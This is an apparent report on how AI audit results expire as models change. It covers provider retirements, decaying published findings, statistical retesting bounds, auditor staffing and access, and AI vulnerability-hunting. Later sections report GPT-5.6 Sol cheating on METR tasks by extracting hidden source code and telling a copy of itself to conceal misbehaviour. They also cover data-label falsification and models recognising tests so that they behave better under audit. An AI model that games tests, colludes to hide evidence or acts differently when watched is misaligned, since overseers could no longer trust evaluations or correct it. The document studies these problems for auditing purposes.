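Published evidence lags well behind these releases. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, and the median one appeared 474 days after the release of the model it tested, compared with 281 days in Iacono's smaller sample. In 2024, the median was 504 days for journal articles but 226 for preprints, so much of the delay probably comes from journals. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) cites an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

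### What happened to four audited models in a year

Facchini's repeated audit of investment decisions used 248,400 queries over 13 months. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, gender and university varied. The audit mainly measured how much the models favoured graduates of Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua over graduates of less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair.

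GPT-4.1 was the only original model still available in September 2026, and Facchini sent it the same prompts as a year earlier. Its average bonus for elite graduates fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. A bonus for French founders over white American ones disappeared, and the penalty for attending a Chinese university instead of an American one shrank by 60%.

Facchini measured nine effects, and a joint test of all nine showed a significant change (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the difference over the year. But the 2025 responses were saved without a record of which model had produced them, so Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or had substituted another model.

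The other three models became unavailable within nine months of the first test. On May 14, 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Mistral retired its model on May 31, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

The preference for elite graduates persisted in later models. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across models from five developers. In October 2026, Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches, and the preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

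However, the size and form of the bias changed. DeepSeek's old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount received shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported a much smaller bias. Facchini tested the successor a year after the original, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference existed when DeepSeek released the new model.

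Facchini also examined how much warning providers promise before they retire a model:

| Provider | Notice in its documentation | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |
| Google | None stated for stable models | About 3.5 months |

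In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Large customers may have better terms. One person coded all the documents, with help from a language model.

Retirement notices do not cover every change. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, which an auditor who examined only the model's answers would not see.

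### One year of validity in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 allows a longer interval than any of these notice periods. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

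If Facchini's four models had been hiring tools, an audit from September 14, 2025 would have satisfied the law for a year. By the end of that year, three of the models were gone and the fourth behaved differently. The comparison is imperfect because the law covers whole tools, which can include much more than a language model. But this also means a vendor can replace the model inside a tool without changing the tool's name. The audit would probably still be right that the tool favoured certain candidates, but its figures for how much could be badly wrong.

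The law's effect also depends on the city's enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller found "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Changes within weeks

Some changes are too brief for an annual audit to catch. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on a month in which chatbots rated the actions of US presidents every day. On five of the seven days from September 15 to 21, 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings. It normally rated no more than 2.5% of actions as having no material long-run effect, but the share rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic had documented no change to Opus 5's system prompt, and the researchers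 could not identify the cause.

Facchini also found that Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks, though the model's name and settings stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so this could be a real change or unusually large variation between runs.

Other models have been stable for a month or more. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day from September 24. The model answered 58.4% correctly in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. None of the differences was significant, though the test could easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points. It also covered only questions with right answers, mostly in science and mathematics, so it could have missed an episode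 like Opus 5's, which appeared only in that model's judgments.

Small differences between models are especially unreliable. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models spot false citations, compared two Anthropic models in May and September 2026 with the same prompts and settings. Their scores were 0.3 percentage points apart both times, but the order reversed, so an auditor's ranking from May would have been wrong by September.

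### Which published findings still hold

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models. They ran each test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, then fitted a trend line to see how much of the original effect remained.

| Result by September 2026 | Share of claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
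| Expired (a fifth of the effect or less remains) | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing references |
| Weakened | 34% | Susceptibility to jailbreaks, some social biases |
| Persisted | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 6% | Favouring their own answers when acting as judges |

Most of the expired claims described things earlier models could not do. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely invented any. A claim can expire by this measure even if some models still show the effect strongly, so an auditor should not drop a test just because the average model now passes it.

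Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) that the expired effects lasted about 16 months on average after publication. A tendency to overthink simple arithmetic was gone in six weeks, while a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years. The average excludes effects that have not expired. About 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication, so the typical effect lasts longer than 16 months, although it may have weakened by then.

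These figures describe only how known problems fade. Queen and Zou started with effects that someone had already published, so their sample could not include a failure that first arose in a 2026 model. A reader who relies on an old audit report will be too cautious if the developer has since removed a failure it lists, but unprotected if an update has introduced a failure that the audit correctly found to be absent.

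Fan and colleagues gave the same five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to 12 open models, three generations from each of four families. From one generation to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone. The newer model did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons. Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between two generations released about three months apart.

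Fan and colleagues tested only fairly small models and used modified versions of four of the five tests, so the changes may differ in size for the leading commercial models. Facchini measured one group of biases, and Queen and Zou chose widely cited claims. None of these studies gives a general rate at which safety evidence expires.

### Testing a new version from scratch

If nothing carries over, auditors have to test each version as if they knew nothing about it. The calculation that limited the rate of undiscovered jailbreaks per hour of searching also works for individual tests. If n independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per test is about

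3/n

If auditors see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.74/n.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

A system that meets a bound of 1 failure in 1,000 requests could still fail up to 1,000 times a day if it handles a million requests daily. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can extrapolate from smaller samples to rarer behaviours, but each new version would need a new forecast.

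The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 1% of medical questions and never on anything else. If 30 of the 3,000 tests are medical, auditors have a 74% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a bound of 1 in 1,000. If half the questions in real use are medical, the true failure rate is 1 in 200. Attackers are an even worse case, because they look for questions the model fails on and repeat them.

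Similar tests also provide less evidence than independent ones. If auditors write 300 questions and reword each one ten times, the results may support a bound on the failure rate closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers assessors who cannot rule out that results depend on one another. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a long run of successes provides no more evidence than a single success.

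### When similarity lets evidence carry over

Repeating a whole audit is wasteful if most of the system has not changed. After the Amazon report, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 without changing the model's weights. Earlier tests of the model's knowledge without its filters should still have applied, but tests of the whole product needed repeating. This reasoning assumes that auditors know exactly what changed and that the change does not affect other components. It would fail if, for example, a new filter blocked a warning that the model used to give.

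Iacono suggests "bridging" older claims to newer models where the extra work is justified. Auditors could do this by running a sample of the old tests on both versions. If both versions get the same result on each of 200 tests, the 3/n rule implies that they differ on at most about 1.5% of similar cases. That may be enough to carry over a finding that a model gives biased answers a third of the time, but it is far too loose to carry over a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 paired tests, so checking whether a low failure rate still holds can require as much testing as measuring it again.

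Evidence may also carry over because all the models in a group share a property. Facchini argues that the preference for elite graduates comes from similar training data and methods, which would explain why it appeared in models from five developers. If so, an auditor can expect it in the next model and should test for it early. That expectation would be wrong if a developer changed the data or trained the preference away. The auditor would also need to look for new forms of the bias, such as DeepSeek's shift from larger investments to more frequent ones.

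The argument for carrying an audit result over to the next version is much stronger when the audit found a failure than when it found none. A shared cause can keep producing the same failure across versions, but any of the many changes in a new release can introduce a failure that the old model lacked. The falls in Qwen's scores show that a good result for one generation does not guarantee a good result for the next.

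### Discounting the earlier record

With Bayesian methods, an assessor can give earlier evidence some weight without treating the new version as identical. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different failure rates, and updates it after each test.

The prior matters because a clean record alone supports only modest predictions. Suppose an assessor starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next m will also succeed is

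(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 successes in a row, the chance of another 3,000 in a row is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini made this kind of argument in 1993 against claims that testing alone could establish extremely high reliability. Stronger predictions require other evidence, which could include the record of an earlier version.

Say that auditors think there are two possibilities: either a new version practically never fails in a certain way, or it does so at least once in 1,000 uses. Let c be their confidence in the first possibility before they test it, based on the earlier version's record and what they know about the change. After n successful tests, their confidence is at least

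c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.999^n)

| Illustration (invented numbers): confidence before testing | Successful tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2,940 |
| 80% | about 1,560 |
| 90% | about 750 |
| 95% | none |

Auditors who are 90% confident at the start need only a quarter of the 3,000 tests, but the saving is valid only if that confidence is justified. If similar updates have caused this kind of failure one time in three, starting at 90% is unjustified, however well the old version performed. The last row is the most dangerous because auditors using it could approve a new version without testing it.

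The two possibilities also leave out failure rates just below 1 in 1,000. If auditors believed only that the rate was probably below that limit, successful tests might barely raise their confidence, because rates slightly above and slightly below it produce almost the same test results.

Auditors cannot reuse their old probabilities unchanged after an update, even if they are certain that it made nothing worse. Suppose they thought it equally likely that the old version never failed in a certain way or did so once in 100 uses. The developer then makes a change that would cut a failure rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. After 300 successful tests of the new version, auditors who kept the old probabilities would be 95% confident that the failure was absent. The correct figure is 57%, because the change would make the failure rarer, and so harder to detect, without removing it. Littlewood, Strigini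 and colleagues studied this problem in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version thought to be better.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied similar reasoning to autonomous vehicles, whose operators can expand their use in stages as safe driving accumulates. Suppose assessors are initially 90% confident that a vehicle cannot cause a certain kind of accident. After one stage without such an accident, the chance of completing another stage of the same length without one is at least 97%, even under the worst assumption about the remaining 10%. If the next stage is ten times as long, the chance is at least 92%. These figures assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. The assessors would have to reconsider their confidence if the software were updated between stages or the vehicle were moved to a city with different roads.

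After a failure is fixed, auditors can either keep the record that contains it or start a new one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the whole record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more conservative than starting again.

The difference between keeping the record and starting again depends on when the failure occurred. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, a record with one failure needs about 4,740 tests in total. If the failure came on test 500, keeping the record means another 4,240 successful tests, compared with 3,000 for starting again. If it came on test 2,500, keeping the record means only 2,240 more, so starting again is stricter. A cautious auditor could require whichever number is larger. Under either approach, the remaining tests could still miss a rare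 new failure introduced by the fix.

All these methods need an accurate record of past failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines what assessors can conclude when they are unsure which failures occurred. To remain conservative, they must use the lowest confidence that any possible version of the record would support. In one example with two failures, that confidence was zero, no matter how many failure-free results the software had accumulated. Operators of language models face the same difficulty when users don't notice or report wrong answers. Months of use without a recorded failure may then reflect gaps in reporting more than the model's reliability.

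## How much can human auditors examine, and what changes when AI joins the search?

Retesting every new version takes skilled people and time, and auditors are short of both. The number of audits they can complete depends on how quickly they can get access to a system, design tests, search for failures, check what they find and publish the results. AI can now do much of the searching, at least for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. People still do much of the checking and repair, and unchecked findings have begun to pile up.

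### Small teams and short visits

The teams that examine leading AI companies are small. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which people looked for ways around the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on this at Anthropic. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on it at OpenAI.

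A larger project produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees.

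In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months.

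| Assessment | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring (METR) | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring (METR and Redwood) | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic (METR) | about 2.5 | 11 weeks | about 28 |
| Scheming in OpenAI's models (Apollo, planned) | 6 | 4 months | about 100, if full-time |

Together these come to less than three years of work for one person. The published accounts give staff numbers and dates, but not how many hours went into designing tests, running them or checking the results, so outsiders can't tell which stage took the longest.

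Tests before a release can be much shorter. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has tested for developers. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. The list has seven entries for 2025 and eight for 2026, about one every six weeks this year. One of the eight is Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

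Suitable people are hard to find, and this may limit audits more than money does. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot examine work that none of them understands. By that standard, two or three people could cover only a small part of a large AI company.

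### How much access auditors get

Chiodo also argues that unless auditors can talk to the people who wrote the documents, a million documents are no more useful than none. This is one argument for embedding auditors in a company, where they can ask its staff questions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions.

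When METR assessed research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which weakens one of the main reasons for having an outside audit.

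OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish the results. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

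In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Even this limited access goes beyond what outside testers usually had before. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without its safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

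Access determines which failures auditors can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the model was finished, so Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it. In the discovery models' terms, *b* was zero for anyone who saw only the final version, so more hours of testing would not have helped.

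Working inside a company also has a drawback. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding is likely to lead to "cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with developers may become reluctant to criticise them. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which can limit financial ties but are less likely to prevent friendships between auditors and developers.

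### Tests that stop working

Auditors also need tests that are hard enough for new models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because the survey was so small.

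Apollo has had similar trouble with its tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from October 2026, came close to the maximum score and did better than people. Such a result shows that the model is at least as capable as the hardest test requires, but not how much more it could do. Auditors then have to write harder tests before they can measure the next model, which takes time they could have spent searching.

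Even a hard test needs careful scoring. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how its staff treated such attempts:

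| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An automated scorer that checked only whether the model's answer was right would have produced the figure in the last row, which is at least 24 times the figure in the first.

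### How long results take to appear

Publication can take from a few days to several months. METR published its summary of Opus 5.5 on the day of the model's release, and its assessment of research at Anthropic a week after the work ended. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work after 29 days, and a review of the March 3 revision appeared the same day, nine days after that revision.

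Other reviews were much slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that existed on July 15 and appeared 113 days later, on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By the time the public learned of this, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later.

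Broad assessments are also slow to repeat. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small operations without permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months, but tentatively planned the next such assessment for late 2026.

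### Claude searches Firefox and open-source code

AI has sped up the search for software vulnerabilities far more than any of these arrangements has sped up audits of AI. In April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners began using Claude Mythos Preview to search important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

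Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers, but this is one partner's judgment, not a controlled comparison. The tenfold increase is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the partners spent on the search, which Anthropic was subsidising.

Firefox is the clearest example of a renewed surge. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Atefi and colleagues counted a similar number of original security reports for Firefox, 268, in all of 2021, after several years of decline. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a vulnerability, but the earlier decline in reports did not mean that Firefox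 was running out of vulnerabilities.

Claude also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. People had missed it for most of the period in which Ozment and Schechter saw discoveries of old vulnerabilities decline, and for two decades afterwards. This is consistent with their result, because the vulnerabilities that people could find may have been running out even though a new kind of search can find others.

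### Refitting a forecast after the search changes

When a new tool reaches failures that earlier searches could not, a forecast based on the old discoveries no longer applies. Suppose auditors have spent 100 weeks searching a system with 100 failures they can reach, with *b* at 0.05 a week. They have found 99 and expect almost no more. They then adopt an AI tool that can reach another 200 failures with the same *b*. Discoveries jump to ten a week at first, and the tool finds 126 new failures in its first 20 weeks.

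| Illustration (invented numbers): data in the Goel-Okumoto fit | Estimated failures remaining at week 120 |
|---|---|
| First 100 weeks | fewer than 1 |
| All 120 weeks | no finite estimate |
| The 20 weeks since the change | about 74 |

Only the last estimate is right. The fit to all 120 weeks fails because more than half of the discoveries came at the end, so the rate of discovery does not appear to slow. Auditors should therefore measure time from the day the search changes and count only failures they did not already know about.

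Starting over with a new tool also leaves auditors with little data. With 20 weeks of data, chance alone would commonly put the estimated total for the new tool anywhere from about 170 to 260 failures. With ten weeks, the range would be about 130 to 770. Auditors who adopted each new version of Mythos as their search tool would have had to start over every ten to 12 weeks in 2026. At that pace, they might never have enough data for a useful estimate, even if the system they were examining stayed the same.

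### People become the bottleneck

Anthropic also uses Claude to search open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. A public dashboard tracks what happens to the findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes its first figures, from May 22, when 1,596 vulnerabilities had been reported to 281 projects and 97 of those vulnerabilities had patches. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2.

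| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, reports rose by about 149 a week and patches by about 23. The search therefore fails the repair test, even though maintainers were patching faster than before. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some maintainers fix vulnerabilities without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patches itself. Many of the reports were also recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a vulnerability before Anthropic publishes the details.

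Human review is even slower than these figures suggest. Six outside security firms reproduce each candidate, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or 17%. They had done at least about 1,700 of those reviews before May 22, so they have since averaged at most about 200 a week. The number of candidates grew by about 640 a week, although the November total includes finds by other Claude models that the May total may have left out. About 28,000 candidates had not yet gone to the firms or to maintainers. At 200 a week, reviewing them would take more than two and a half years, even if Claude found nothing else.

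Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". But if the six firms worked twice as fast, more reports would be left waiting for maintainers to patch them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need time to design patches and were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written reports from other people.

Anthropic has sent 3,225 of its reports, almost two-thirds of the total, to maintainers without outside review. Some maintainers had asked for this. It gets warnings to them sooner but leaves them to sort out the false ones. The people who run bounty programs face the same kind of work as more participants use AI to prepare their reports. They can refuse to pay for a false report, but only after someone has read it.

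Repair is much faster when organisations fix their own code. Anthropic's customers used another of its models, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These bugs may have been easier to fix, but the customers also did not have to wait for volunteers. Similarly, AI developers control the systems that auditors examine, but retraining a model or adding a filter may leave the underlying weakness in place.

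### False alarms and double counting

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed the most serious-looking candidates first, so the figure may not apply to the rest. It also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Claude's judgments of severity were less reliable. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those examined. An audit that relied on the model's ratings would have overstated the number of serious vulnerabilities by more than half.

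The model also reported some bugs more than once. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of reports fell between October and November because many turned out to be duplicates of the model's other findings. A discovery curve based on the October total would have been too high, and estimates such as Chao1 could be even further off.

Outsiders can verify only part of this. Anthropic withholds the details of a vulnerability until the time for fixing it has passed. The security company VulnCheck noted that the dashboard listed 27 fixed vulnerabilities nearly three weeks after it opened, although Anthropic had counted 88 security advisories. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in advance, so people can later check that nobody has altered the finding.

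False alarms would be a greater problem in an audit of an AI system. Anyone can confirm that an input crashes a program by rerunning it, but a person may need to read a whole conversation to decide whether a model behaved unacceptably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI auditor reads a million conversations, 100 of which contain a serious failure. It flags 95 of these, along with 1% of the harmless ones. People then have 10,094 conversations to check, and fewer than one in 100 contains a serious failure.

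At five minutes per flagged conversation, the checking would take one person 21 weeks, three-quarters of the time METR's staff spent on their assessment of research at Anthropic. If the AI auditor flagged only 0.1% of the harmless conversations, the checking would take just over two weeks. Doubling the number of conversations the AI auditor reads would double the checking. Once checking is the bottleneck, improving the AI auditor's accuracy therefore helps more than increasing its speed.

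### Auditors that share the system's blind spots

A developer could use a second AI model to check the first one's findings, which works best if the two make different mistakes. Models from the same family may overlook the same failures, as two teams with shared tools do. The published figures on Claude's searches don't show how large this overlap would be in an audit of an AI system.

A model may also help another model hide something. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring caught these attempts, but they are still a good reason not to let copies of a model be its only auditors. Planted failures would help here too, particularly if people wrote them without help from either model.

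### Models that recognise a test

An AI auditor can run far more tests than a person, but the extra tests are of little use if the system behaves better when it detects a test. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of samples from Astra included a mention that it might be in a test. Because of this, and because it had three days for testing, Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

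Astra's stated awareness of being tested cannot explain the whole improvement. If Astra had falsified labels at Sol's rate whenever it did not mention a test, its overall rate would have been at least 17%. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, and that this is no longer visible in newer models.

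Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. An auditor who tests a model from inside its developer's offices could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

Running more tests does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Auditors will measure a failure rate of about 0.1% however many tests they run, and more tests will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. If the model recognises every test, auditors will find no failures and the discovery curve will be flat from the start.

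Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being checked. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling would at least show whether a model behaves worse in use than in tests, and an AI auditor could read far more samples than people could. But sampling would not find failures that nobody has triggered yet, so auditors would still need to search for those with tests that the model may detect.

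## How often should a changing system be re-evaluated?

Evaluating a system too rarely leaves people relying on results that may no longer be true, while evaluating it too often uses up money and auditors' limited time. The best interval depends on how fast the system changes, how much time and money each evaluation takes, and how much harm outdated results do.

### Deriving an interval from drift

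*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) adapts a calculation that Duncan published in 1956 for manufacturers deciding how often to sample their products. It treats a system's reliability as a hidden score that changes unpredictably. An evaluation estimates the score, but the estimate becomes less certain over time as the score changes.

They measure uncertainty as a variance, the square of the typical error. If an evaluation leaves a variance of P and drift adds q each week, the variance after s weeks is P + qs. Its average over an interval of h weeks is P + qh/2. Let c be the cost of one evaluation, and let κ (kappa) be the weekly cost of each unit of variance, which comes from making worse decisions about repairs. The average cost per week is then

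c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. If each evaluation is precise, P hardly depends on h, and the total is lowest when −c/h² + κq/2 = 0. This gives

h = √(2c/(κq))

Suppose that an evaluation costs $8,000 and κq is $1,000 per week squared. The best interval is √16, or four weeks.

| Illustration (invented numbers): interval | Evaluation, per week | Drift, per week | Total |
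|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $8,000 | $500 | $8,500 |
| 2 weeks | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 weeks | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 8 weeks | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 16 weeks | $500 | $8,000 | $8,500 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more, so a rough estimate of drift is often good enough. If the system drifts four times as fast, the best interval halves to two weeks and the total cost doubles to $8,000 a week.

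The interval also depends on how many people use the system, because κ rises with the number of failures that a wrong decision allows. Quadrupling use halves the interval even if drift stays the same. A company that counts only its own losses will evaluate too rarely from the public's point of view. If other people's losses from failures are three times the company's, the best interval for everyone is half the best interval for the company.

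The formula assumes precise evaluations and gradual change. When evaluations are noisy, the best interval is somewhat shorter, because auditors then rely partly on earlier results, and those are less useful after a long gap.

### One company's fortnightly evaluations

Zhang and Esposito applied the model to Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. They marked nine aspects of each interview, such as how the agent structured the conversation and how long it took to respond. Adjusted for differences between reviewers, the agent's overall score rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

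The company logged three updates to the live agent that affected its behaviour. Apart from these, the score typically moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a week, so q was 0.086², or about 0.0074. The largest change around an update was 0.20 standard deviations. Drift alone would make the uncertainty that large after 0.20²/0.0074, or 5.4 weeks. Allowing for the uncertainty left by the last evaluation reduces this to about five weeks. After that, the company could not tell whether a change as big as its biggest update had happened.

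The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, and it depends heavily on one unexplained jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito set that jump aside, their estimate of the remaining unexplained drift fell to zero. The jump could have come from an unlogged change at micro1, an unannounced update by the supplier of the underlying model, or a change in who was being interviewed.

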